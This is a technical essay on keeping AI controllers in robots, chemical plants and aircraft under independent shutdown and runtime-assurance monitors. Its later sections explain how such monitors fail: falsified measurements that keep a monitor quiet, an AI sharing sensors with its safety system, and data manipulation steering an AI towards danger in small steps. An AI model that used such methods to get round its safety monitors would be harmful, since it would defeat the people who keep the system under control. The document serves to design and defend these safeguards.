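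The new standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1, is still a draft. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The standard can apply to robots on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on installing the robots for particular uses, is to follow.

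ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin of the US Association for Advancing Automation expects publication around May 2028. By mid-2026 the text had reached consultation as a committee draft. In September it was still under committee review, and the member countries had yet to vote. A European version is also in preparation. ISS's *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1* (2026), a project entry from the Serbian standards institute, links it to the EU's 2023 machinery regulation.

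Agility plans to give selected customers the Digit 5 in the first half of 2027 and to put it on general sale by the end of that year, so its first users will probably have to judge its safety before the standard exists. Research offers them only partial help. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most deal with physical safety, including collision avoidance and control after hardware faults. Fewer deal with cybersecurity or standards, and current research has been slow to adopt the standards that do exist.

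The incidents reported so far have been minor. In a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in summer 2026, makers said they knew of nobody a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed, although one robot had danced out of control in a restaurant and another had kicked a small child during a performance in China. In September, a humanoid in China kicked its developer during a demonstration and knocked the remote control out of his hand, according to Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026). He dodged a second kick and was unhurt.

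The cause is unknown, but if that remote control was the means of stopping the robot, the robot had disabled its own trigger path. This could happen without a software failure. An FMEA of the remote control's electronics would probably have missed the case, but an analyst using STPA might have found it by asking how a stop command could fail to arrive. A stop button on a wall, or a robot that stops when the remote control no longer detects a hand on it, would have avoided the problem.

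A customer in an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, pushed a humanoid robot, which then approached him and made kicking movements until staff stopped it. Video of the incident does not show whether the robot's own software, a programmed routine or a remote operator produced the movements.

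## A chemical plant with an AI controller and a separate shutdown system

Chemical companies separated the equipment that stops a process from the equipment that runs it long before any of them tried an AI controller. ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan, tried one in January 2022, when the business still belonged to the chemical company JSR. It let a machine-learning controller from the automation company Yokogawa operate two valves on a distillation column, and the plant continued to rely on its existing interlocks and safety functions.

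### The column at Yokkaichi

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat at the bottom makes the substance with the lower boiling point rise as vapour, and the remaining liquid collects below. The column at Yokkaichi produces butadiene, a raw material for rubber, from a mixture whose components boil at almost the same temperature, so a small disturbance can spoil the product. The plant heats the column partly with steam and partly with waste heat from other processes, which varies in supply. Rain and snow also cool the column.

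Plants of this kind mostly use PID control, in which a simple formula adjusts a valve according to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. Advanced process control adds a mathematical model that sets targets for the PID loops. Neither method could manage the two valves that control the liquid level and the use of waste heat, so operators adjusted them by hand.

Yokogawa's program, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), uses reinforcement learning. It tries out actions, receives a score for each result and adjusts its choices to score higher. It trained on a simulator of the plant, where mistakes could do no damage. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi of Yokogawa, one of the inventors, says that about 30 learning trials are enough because engineers built their knowledge of plant control into the algorithm.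 Other AI products for plants pass a target to a conventional PID loop or advise an operator. FKDPP sets the valve opening itself, so a bad output does not pass through a PID loop before it reaches the valve.

The two companies checked the trained model against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. Next, operators typed the AI's proposed values into the distributed control system (DCS), the computer network that the control room uses to run the plant. After these checks, the AI ran the valves for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022, until the plant stopped for annual maintenance. According to Yokogawa (2022), the products met the specification and staff had little to do but watch. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Yokogawa's vice president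 Kenji Hasegawa, adds that the project counted as a success only if the AI ran the column for at least 30 days.

The test resumed after the maintenance. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller after almost a year of operation. Outdoor temperatures had varied by about 40 °C over the year, and the column had used 40% less steam than under manual control. In Yokogawa's undated account *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the AI keeps the liquid level within 5% of its target and that they would like to reach 2%.

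Yokogawa's accounts differ on whether the model changed, which matters for safety. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during the maintenance stop. According to the undated account, a new and more stable version went into use in April 2022. If the model did change, the 35 days in winter are only weak evidence about the new version.

The same algorithm now runs in a larger plant, Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents control the removal of acid gas there, and that they too rely on the plant's existing safety functions. In the first results, use of steam and of amine, the liquid that absorbs the gas, fell by 10 to 15%, but a detailed evaluation was still under way. All of these figures come from the supplier, Yokogawa, and its customers. Yokogawa also sponsored the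 2026 conference coverage that includes Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

### Two ways to stop the AI

Yokogawa lists three protections for the 2022 test: the existing interlocks, other existing safety functions, and planned responses to an AI malfunction. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, for example by keeping a pump from starting while its outlet is closed.

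A collection of examples from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency describes the project in 2021, when operators still decided on every value. The developers limited the AI's output to a range that matched the permitted operating conditions of the equipment. A diagram shows fixed rules that can overwrite the output, and a separate group of interlocks and alarms that has its own input and does not depend on the AI. But the collection uses nearly the same diagram for other companies' projects, so the diagram is weak evidence of how JSR wired its plant. Operators stopped deciding on each value when the AI took over in 2022.

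The milder of the two safe states is to run the plant without the AI. Staff told Yokogawa that they weren't worried because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. But in normal operation, an operator set these two valves by hand. Stopping the AI therefore hands control to a person, which works only while someone in the control room still knows how to set the valves. The companies also gave the retirement of experienced staff as a reason for using AI, so the fallback relies on a skill that they expect to become scarce.

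This handover also appears to depend on a person to trigger it. During the 35 days, operators telephoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways that had not occurred to them. It is hard for an operator to tell an unfamiliar but good move from a bad one. A telephone call may be quick enough for a slow process, but Yokogawa's accounts do not describe the planned responses or any automatic trigger for stopping the AI.

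The staff also say that FKDPP can operate both valves at once, which a person cannot do. A hazard analysis therefore has to cover more commands. For example, if engineers had sized a column's pressure relief on the assumption that only one heating valve would be wide open at a time, they would have to repeat the calculation before connecting such a controller. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that JSR overlooked this.

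The more drastic safe state is to shut the process down by cutting the heat and the feed while cooling continues. In a column with two sources of heat, the shutdown has to cut both. Even then, operators cannot leave butadiene standing indefinitely, because it can form a solid polymer that keeps growing and may eventually burst the pipes.

### Safety instrumented systems

IEC 61511 applies the general functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, to the process industries. It uses the term "safety instrumented system" (SIS) for the equipment that carries out a protective shutdown. An SIS consists of sensors, a logic solver (usually a specialised computer) and final elements (mostly valves). Each of its tasks is a safety instrumented function, such as "if the pressure in the column exceeds 6 bar, close both heating valves within ten seconds".

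As with the warehouse truck's spring-applied brakes, loss of power normally triggers the shutdown. In a typical shutdown valve, compressed air holds back a spring, and a small electric valve keeps the air in as long as the logic solver supplies it with current. The spring closes the shutdown valve if the logic solver cuts the current, the cable breaks, the power fails or the air supply leaks away. The drawback is that a loose wire can stop production. Some functions, such as fire-fighting pumps, cannot work this way because they need power to run. They need backup power supplies and alarms that report a broken circuit.

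The SIS has its own sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control. IEC 61511 requires enough separation that normal control cannot compromise the safety functions. If a sensor's failure would both upset normal control and disable the protection against that upset, the standard allows the two systems to share that sensor only after an analysis has shown that the overall risk is acceptable. The SIS may send its data to the control room, where a difference between two pressure readings can reveal that one sensor has drifted. The AI should have no way to send anything to the SIS.

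The standard grades safety instrumented functions by safety integrity level (SIL), according to their probability of failure on demand:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

To claim a safety integrity level, the designers must follow rules for specification, software, testing and changes, as well as show a low enough calculated probability of failure. The calculation is based on the failure rates of parts, so it would not account for a mistake in the trip logic.

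### How often the shutdown may fail

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to determine which level they need. They estimate how often an event that could lead to an accident occurs, then multiply that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection fails. The figures below are illustrative and do not describe the plant at Yokkaichi.

Suppose the AI overheats a column dangerously 0.2 times a year, or once in five years. A relief valve, which the pressure itself pushes open against a spring, fails once in 100 demands. The company accepts at most 0.00001 disasters a year, or one in 100,000 years. Then

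0.2 × 0.01 × PFD ≤ 0.00001, so PFD ≤ 0.005,

where PFD is the shutdown system's probability of failure on demand. The shutdown may fail at most 5 times in 1,000, which calls for SIL 2.

An operator who closes the valve when an alarm sounds can count as another layer of protection. This requires an alarm that does not depend on the equipment that has just failed, and enough time for the operator to respond. Operators who have not touched the valves for a year may need longer. If the operator failed only one time in ten, the shutdown system could fail ten times as often for the same overall risk.

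The least certain number is the rate of 0.2 dangerous excursions a year. IEC 61511 does not allow designers to assume fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 0.09 a year, for a control system that was not built to the standard. Learned controllers have no established figure, and a test as short as the one at Yokkaichi is weak evidence, because an AI that caused two dangerous excursions a year would still have an 83% chance of completing 35 days without one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.2 a year, a company would need 15 years without an excursion. Staff at Yokkaichi put the reliability of their model at 100%, but they were describing their own experience with it, which is far too short to support that figure.

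Plant owners in Japan knew of this difficulty before the test. In the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes' *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), one owner explains that the company would entrust only non-critical equipment to AI, because nobody had assessed its reliability well enough. The guidelines offer a procedure for assessing and improving the AI itself. Layer-of-protection analysis instead suits the approach TR 5469 favours, which is to design the system to stay safe even if the AI performs badly.

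### One channel or two

Suppose the shutdown system has one channel, meaning one sensor, one logic solver and one set of valves. Its rate of dangerous undetected failures, λ, is one per million hours. A valve stuck open is one such failure, because nobody notices it until a test or a real emergency. Staff test the whole channel once a year, so the test interval T is 8,760 hours.

Just after a test, the channel almost certainly works. The probability that it has failed then grows to about λT = 0.0088 by the end of the year. The average over the year is

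PFD = λT / 2 = 0.0044.

This is just under the limit of 0.005. If the company tested only every two years to save money, the figure would double to 0.0088 and the plant would miss its target, even though no part had become less reliable.

With two channels, either of which can shut the process down, both have to fail. If they are fully independent, the probability at time t is (λt)², and its average over the year is

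PFD = (λT)² / 3 = 0.00003.

The second channel appears to make the system about 170 times as good. But a common-cause failure can disable both. One technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly, or both valves may come from the same faulty batch. Engineers allow for this with a factor β, the proportion of a channel's failures that also disable the other. The formula becomes

PFD = β·λT / 2 + ((1 − β)·λT)² / 3.

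For β = 10%, the first term is 0.00044 and the second is 0.00002, for a total of about 0.0005. The second channel now reduces the risk by a factor of only nine or ten, and common-cause failures account for about 95% of what remains. A third channel with the same weaknesses would hardly help. Many plants still install three and shut down only when at least two signal a trip, so that one faulty sensor cannot cause a spurious shutdown.

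The second channel helps even when the AI's failure rate is unknown. With one channel, the plant meets its target only if the AI causes no more than 0.23 excursions a year. Adding a second channel with β = 10% raises that limit to about two a year by the same arithmetic, although IEC 61511 uses a different measure of reliability when demands come more than once a year. The shutdown system can therefore still be adequate if the AI causes several times as many excursions as the company expected.

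### A sensor shared with the AI

The multiplication is valid only if the event that starts the accident does not also disable a layer of protection. Suppose the AI and the shutdown system read the same pressure sensor. If the sensor sticks at a low value, the AI adds heat to a column that is already too hot, and the shutdown system detects nothing wrong, so its probability of failure in this kind of accident is 1.

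If 5% of the 0.2 excursions a year begin this way, that makes 0.01 a year with only the relief valve left:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 disasters a year.

The other 95% add 0.19 × 0.01 × 0.0044 = 0.000008. The total is about 0.00011, or 11 times the target. The table compares the possible designs.

| Shutdown system | PFD when the AI alone is at fault | Disasters per year | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
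| One channel with its own sensor | 0.0044 | 0.000009 | 0.9 |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.00003 | 0.00000005 | 0.005 |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared | 0.0005 | 0.0000009 | 0.09 |
| One channel, sensor shared with the AI | 0.0044 | 0.00011 | 11 |
| Two channels, both on the shared sensor | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 10 |

A second logic solver and a second set of valves barely help in the last row, because they act on the same wrong reading. Adding a second sensor that the AI does not use brings the plant back well within its target. Without one, a single-channel plant meets the target only if no more than about one excursion in 1,600 has a shared cause.

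A learned controller makes this kind of sharing more likely. In the Yokogawa announcement, Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed FKDPP with Yokogawa, says that FKDPP has to take account of a large number of sensors. A well-maintained safety sensor is a tempting input for developers. The published accounts do not say which sensors the AI at Yokkaichi reads, or whether the shutdown system uses any of them, so they establish at most that the shutdown system's logic is independent.

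### The Triton attack

These calculations deal with equipment that fails by chance. In 2017, intruders attacked the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They went through the company's network to reach the workstation engineers used to program the controllers, and installed malicious software that could alter the protective logic. Security researchers named the software Triton. The attack was discovered because some of the controllers detected a fault that August and shut the process down.

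The fail-safe design worked, but only because the intruders' software caused a fault. Otherwise, the plant might have kept running with a shutdown system that appeared to work but would not have acted. In the example above, such a failure would leave only the relief valve, which has no software to attack, and would raise the expected number of disasters from 0.000009 to 0.002 a year, 200 times the target.

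Safety controllers of this type have a physical key switch that can block changes to their program. At the attacked plant, the switch was reportedly in the position that allowed changes. The controllers were separate devices with their own logic, but a network connection and the habit of leaving the switch in that position made them less separate.

An AI controller adds another computer connected to the plant. Koelemij (2026), a consultant with over 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that the danger comes more from an AI's authority than from its abilities. He would not permit an AI to change shutdown logic or trip settings, or to suppress or bypass a safety function. He also describes an attack in which somebody manipulates the AI's data or objectives so that it moves the process towards danger in small steps that each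 look reasonable.

A shutdown system can still stop a slow drift of this kind when the pressure reaches the trip point, as long as neither the AI nor the attacker can change that point or falsify the sensor reading. Like any state monitor, it helps less with problems its sensors don't measure, such as an AI repeatedly postponing maintenance. Koelemij's article is an opinion piece and reports no such attack on an industrial AI, but the Triton attackers have already targeted the protective layer his argument depends on.

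### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other government agencies published an advice document, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The other agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

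The agencies note that adding an AI to a plant inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail. They ask owners to add these failure states, and ways to bypass or replace the AI, to their existing safety and incident-response procedures. Owners should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's outputs are no longer good or safe enough. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control.

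CISA and its partners also recommend that buyers negotiate the right to disable AI features built into suppliers' products. They advise training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses, and to keep the skills needed for manual operation. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". NSA (2025), which summarizes the advice, adds that operators should introduce AI only where the benefits clearly outweigh the risks.

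Two of the recommendations are hard to reconcile with a controller like the one at Yokkaichi. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent access to the network. This suits an AI that predicts when a pump will need repair, but an AI that operates valves has to send commands into the network. The agencies also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but the operators at Yokkaichi only monitor.

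The advice is voluntary and leaves the most important design decisions to the owners. The agencies give no numerical threshold for returning to non-AI control and no time limit for the return. They also do not require the component that detects when a threshold is crossed to be independent of the AI. A system whose AI monitors its own performance could therefore comply, even though such models can fail silently. The only worked example with figures is an AI that predicts generator failures, and its figures are business goals such as 25% less downtime. The agencies also mention maintaining a known safe state as a possible task for small learned models in local controllers, but they do not specify what backup such a model should have.

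The owner of a column like the one at Yokkaichi could fill in the gaps as follows. A level sensor that the AI does not use feeds a simple program in the DCS. If the level stays more than 10% away from its target for two minutes, or the AI sends no new value for 30 seconds, the program disconnects the AI, moves both valves to preset positions and calls an operator. The engineers would have to check that these positions are safe in all weather for as long as the operator needs to take over. The pressure trip in the separate shutdown system remains in case the DCS fails. To keep the operators in practice, the company could have them run the column by hand for one eight-hour shift a month, or about 1% of the AI's operating time.

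## Aircraft that switch from a learned controller to a proven one

At a chemical plant, a fallback can move two valves to preset positions and wait for an operator. An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, so if its AI fails, another controller has to fly it. In runtime assurance, an unproven controller flies the aircraft while a monitor tracks the aircraft's state, and a proven fallback controller takes over before recovery becomes impossible.

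The fallback also needs somewhere safe to take the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the method, notes that cars and aircraft that can land vertically may come to rest, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft needs a path it can repeat, such as a circle well clear of the ground. The aircraft can stay safely on such a path only while it has fuel.

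Engineers can retrain the AI without repeating the proof, because the proof covers only the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues write that the method adds to confidence in a system, but caution that designers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

### From Simplex to ASTM F3269

Runtime assurance grew out of the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Krogh, Sha and Chutinan proposed in 1998 for upgrading control software while it runs. Lui Sha developed the idea in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

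*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts correctly but cannot prove the same of a fast one. They run the fast program first, inside a small verified component that stops it from adding, changing or deleting items. They then check whether the list is in order, which is easy. If the fast program finishes late or leaves the list out of order, the slow program sorts it, so the result is always correct and usually fast.

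A flight controller is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a particular command is the right one. Sha's answer is to check only whether the simple controller could still cope after the command. If x is the aircraft's state, u the AI's command, f(x, u) the state that follows, and R the set of states from which the fallback can recover, the rule is:

execute u if f(x, u) is in R; otherwise switch to the fallback.

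A command that passes this test may still be a poor one, but it leaves a way out.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is complex and was new with the aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. To benefit from both controllers, the 777 should stay within the conditions in which the secondary one can keep it stable. Neither controller is learned, but a neural network can serve as the normal controller in the same arrangement.

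The arrangement works only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the simple one, and the simple one always runs on time and works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed. One of Sha's projects builds the simple controller directly into a programmable chip, so an operating system crash cannot stop it.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name "run time assurance" for this framework to work at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in 2013. ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269 for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The second edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing Complex Functions* (2021), may also apply to aspects of crewed aircraft. The unproven controller can be a neural network, a commercial product without available source code, or a human pilot.

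In the standard's architecture, an input manager checks the sensor data, a safety monitor selects the controller, and a switch passes on the output of one controller at a time. Only the monitor can operate the switch, so the AI cannot put itself back in control. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the protective parts need the same level of assurance that the AI's task would otherwise require. If a failure of that task could destroy the aircraft, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the strictest level.

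Designers must also work out where the protection applies. If D(M) is the set of conditions in which a monitor can detect trouble, and D(F) the set in which a fallback can deal with it, the aircraft has protection only in

D = D(M) ∩ D(F).

If no fallback can end a spin, that condition lies outside D, even if a monitor can detect it. The standard forbids relying on the system in that condition.

ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. It also advises them to prevent rapid switching back and forth between controllers and to set an acceptable rate of false alarms, but does not prescribe one. Designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed AI.

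### Three nested sets

The design of the monitor rests on three sets of states, each inside the one before:

- The safe set S contains every state that breaks no safety rule. For ground collisions, this means any state in which the aircraft is above the ground.
- The recoverable set R contains the states from which the fallback, if it took over at once, could keep the aircraft in S.
- The quiet set T contains the states in which the monitor leaves the AI in control.

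In symbols, T ⊆ R ⊆ S. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026), a study of mobile phone networks, uses the same three sets and describes confusing R with S as a common error. An aircraft diving steeply ten metres above a field is still in S, because it has not hit anything, but it is no longer in R. A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches the edge of S will act when the crash is already certain.

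Starting the switch at the edge of R is too late if switching takes time. The AI keeps flying after the aircraft leaves T until the fallback takes over, so the gap between T and R must be wide enough that nothing the AI does during that delay can take the aircraft out of R.

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at v = 100 m/s. The monitor and the switch together take t = 0.5 s, and the fallback can then accelerate the aircraft upwards at a = 40 m/s². During the delay the aircraft loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 m. Stopping the descent takes another 100² / (2 × 40) = 125 m, so the aircraft needs 175 m to level out. If the terrain map may be wrong by 30 m, the monitor has to act at 205 m. In general,

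H = v·t + v²/(2a) + m

where m is the margin for terrain error. The first two terms have the same form as the stopping distance of the warehouse truck.

| Sink rate | Edge of S | Edge of R | Edge of T, where the monitor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 0 m | 31 m | 86 m |
| 100 m/s | 0 m | 125 m | 205 m |
| 150 m/s | 0 m | 281 m | 386 m |
| 200 m/s | 0 m | 500 m | 630 m |

If the monitor acted at a fixed height of 100 m, the aircraft sinking at 100 m/s would hit the ground at about 77 m/s, even if the monitor, the switch and the fallback all worked. The trigger has to depend on the sink rate as well as the height.

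The aircraft loses 50 m during the delay if the AI holds the descent steady. If the AI instead pushes the nose down and accelerates the aircraft towards the ground at 20 m/s² for that half second, the aircraft loses 52.5 m and is then descending at 110 m/s. Levelling out takes a further 151 m, for a total of nearly 204 m. A monitor set to act at 205 m would save the aircraft by about one metre, and only if the terrain map was exact. Designers who assume the worst command within the AI's authority would have to set the trigger at 234 m.

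The result also depends on the fallback's authority. If the fallback could slow the descent at only 20 m/s², stopping it would take 250 m instead of 125 m, and the monitor would have to act at 330 m. If the fallback could only hold the sink rate constant, no height would be enough. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have strictly more authority than the AI, because otherwise it could not undo what the AI did.

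That requirement suits his model, in which a deviation can grow by itself. An aircraft with plenty of height can sometimes recover with a weaker fallback, but a weaker fallback makes R smaller and leaves the AI less room to fly in. Al-Eryani also simulated an overload that the monitor detected correctly. The fallback handled 2 extra phone sessions per period but failed at 5, because the load exceeded its authority.

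### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in the autumn of 2014. It is a runtime assurance system in which the pilot is the unproven controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. When the predicted path would touch the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

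In a 5 g pull, the wings produce lift equal to five times the aircraft's weight. One part balances the weight, and the other four accelerate the aircraft upwards at about 39 m/s², close to the figure in the example. The example is still too simple for real flight, because lift points partly horizontally in a steep dive and an upside-down aircraft must roll before it can pull up. Auto GCAS therefore simulates the recovery during flight instead of relying on a single formula for the height.

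According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system's designers set three priorities in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. They report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance, even though it puts the system's purpose last. On the F-16, the system always uses the same manoeuvre, because engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance and pilots recognise it from their training.

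Several rules follow from the first two priorities. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or turn the system off. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, when the nose is too high relative to the airflow, or when the aircraft is too slow. Lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a 5 g pull requires at least √5, or about 2.2, times the speed at which the aircraft stalls in level flight. Below that speed, the aircraft cannot pull up as hard as the system's prediction assumes.

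Auto GCAS also stays inactive when a subsystem it needs has failed. Otherwise, a navigation unit that reported up as down might cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A chemical plant's shutdown valve instead closes when its signal is lost, because closing is safe whatever caused the loss.

These rules would need to change for an AI pilot. If the protection system fails on an aircraft flown by a person, a conscious, trained pilot is still in control, but on one flown by an AI, the unproven controller would be left flying without protection. The failure would therefore have to trigger a different response, such as a climb under a separate autopilot. People should keep the right to interrupt a recovery or switch off the protection, even when the AI has the controls.

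The best-known rescue happened in May 2016, when a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning at nearly 9 g. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet (5,200 m) to below 8,000 feet (2,400 m) in less than ten seconds. A warning sounded in the cockpit and his instructor radioed him three times from another aircraft, but these warnings needed the pilot to respond. As the instructor made his third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled up. The F-16 recovered less than 3,000 feet (900 m) above the ground.

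The average sink rate in that dive was more than 270 m/s. At that rate, the simple formula gives a recovery height of about 1,050 m without any margin, six times as much as at 100 m/s. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the F-16's maker, Lockheed Martin, credited Auto GCAS with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save requires judging that the pilot would not have recovered unaided, which is easy when the pilot was unconscious.

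The designers also had to prevent nuisance activations. They count a recovery as nuisance-free if it starts after an alert pilot would have pulled up. In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the researchers derived a rule that an activation is acceptable if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground.

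In the example, the aircraft sinks at 100 m/s and the last moment to act comes at 175 m. A trigger at 205 m acts 0.3 seconds earlier. The designers could raise it to nearly 325 m before pilots would regard it as a nuisance. For low flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues also report that test pilots trusted the system more because they knew it was 98% reliable. If that figure means the system fails in 2 of 100 real emergencies, it would reach only SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level in the process industries. That is still a large gain for a pilot who would otherwise have no protection, but it would be weak as the only safeguard for an AI that often flew towards the ground.

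Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain. A pilot who has regained consciousness will normally fly on safely, but an AI with a persistent fault may repeat the same dive. Hobbs and colleagues describe latched systems, which keep the fallback in control until a release condition is met, such as a computer reset supervised by a person. A latched system suits an AI better, provided that the fallback can fly the aircraft until then.

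### Machine-learning agents in the X-62A

The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and fly under experimental controllers. Machine-learning agents from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023 an agent fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming within 2,000 feet (600 m) of it.

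The agents flew with several safeguards. The X-62A can disconnect an experimental controller and return to ordinary F-16 controls if the aircraft exceeds set limits. Safety pilots on board could also switch the agent off. When DARPA and the Air Force announced the dogfights in April 2024, they said the pilots had not needed to do so during them. The announcement did not include the number of automatic disconnections, which would show more directly how often the agents exceeded the limits.

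The programme changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Even if nobody had intervened on any flight, the true rate of interventions could have been as high as 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The software changes weaken the evidence further, because later flights tested different software from earlier ones. They also show why runtime assurance is appealing, because engineers could revise the agents quickly while the protections around them stayed in place.

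The X-62A's safety pilots could trigger the switch away from the AI without relying on its software, but they had to recognise a dangerous manoeuvre in time. In the worked example they would have had 0.5 seconds, which is less than most people need to notice a problem and react. The automatic limits therefore matter most near the ground or another aircraft.

In 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let an AI agent from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated long-range combat, with a pilot on board who could take over. A pilot has more time to intervene in long-range combat than in a dogfight. Smaller aircraft without a cockpit cannot carry a pilot as a safeguard. An appendix to F3269 uses a machine-learning autopilot to show how the monitor and fallback might work in such aircraft.

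### When the monitor's measurements are wrong

These calculations assume that the monitor has accurate readings of the aircraft's height and sink rate. If its altimeter reads 60 m too high, the monitor acts at a true height of 145 m instead of 205 m, and the aircraft hits the ground at about 49 m/s. If the AI uses the same altimeter, the false reading may also have caused the descent. Delayed readings have a similar effect. At a sink rate of 100 m/s, a height reading that is 0.2 seconds old is 20 m too high.

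F3269 guards against bad data with two kinds of check. A range check rejects impossible values, such as a compass heading of 400 degrees. A consistency check compares independent measurements with one another and with how the aircraft can move. A height reading that is 60 m too high would pass the range check, but comparing it with a radar altimeter reading might reveal the error.

An attacker would choose false values that are hard to expose. The Triton intruders set out to alter the protective logic itself, but someone who falsifies measurements can make a monitor produce the wrong result without touching its software. Al-Eryani considers an attacker who controls q measurement channels and can also influence the AI, and proves that a monitor that stays quiet throughout T can guarantee safety if and only if the remaining channels still determine the system's state after any 2q channels are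 removed.

An example with altimeters shows why the number is 2q. If one of two altimeters reads 400 m and the other reads 150 m, the monitor can detect that one is wrong but not which. With a third altimeter, it can identify the wrong one, provided that at most one is false. For q = 1, removing any two of the three still leaves one that gives the height, so three is the minimum number of altimeters that meets the condition.

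A monitor that fails this condition cannot distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one that produces identical readings, however much computing power it has. It can still guarantee safety by always acting on the worst state that fits the readings. With altimeters at 400 m and 150 m, it would assume 150 m and pull up. But an attacker could then force a recovery at will.

In Al-Eryani's simulation, a monitor that accepted an estimate the attacker had chosen did not act in any of the 30 steps, although the system left the safe set at step 16. A monitor that assumed the worst case switched to the fallback at step 13 and kept the system safe. Unnecessary switching reduces performance in a phone network, but in an aircraft it could cause harm, for example by forcing a hard pull-up during refuelling from a tanker. The rules of Auto GCAS would therefore forbid the recovery in that situation, and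 the attacker could use the same rules to keep the protection inactive.

The proof assumes a linear model of a radio network, with no measurement noise and no switching delay. It also assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout and that the AI can steer the system into the state that the measurements hide. With ordinary random noise, the condition is still necessary for a safety guarantee but no longer sufficient. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who says its structural findings matter more than its exact numbers.

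The altimeter argument also applies to aircraft, because it depends only on whether the monitor can distinguish two states. The guarantee does not automatically apply, because aircraft behave nonlinearly near a stall, sensors are noisy, and half a second of delay accounted for 50 m in the example. The safe set also depends on a terrain map, so the monitor's output can be wrong if the map is, even when every sensor measures the aircraft correctly.

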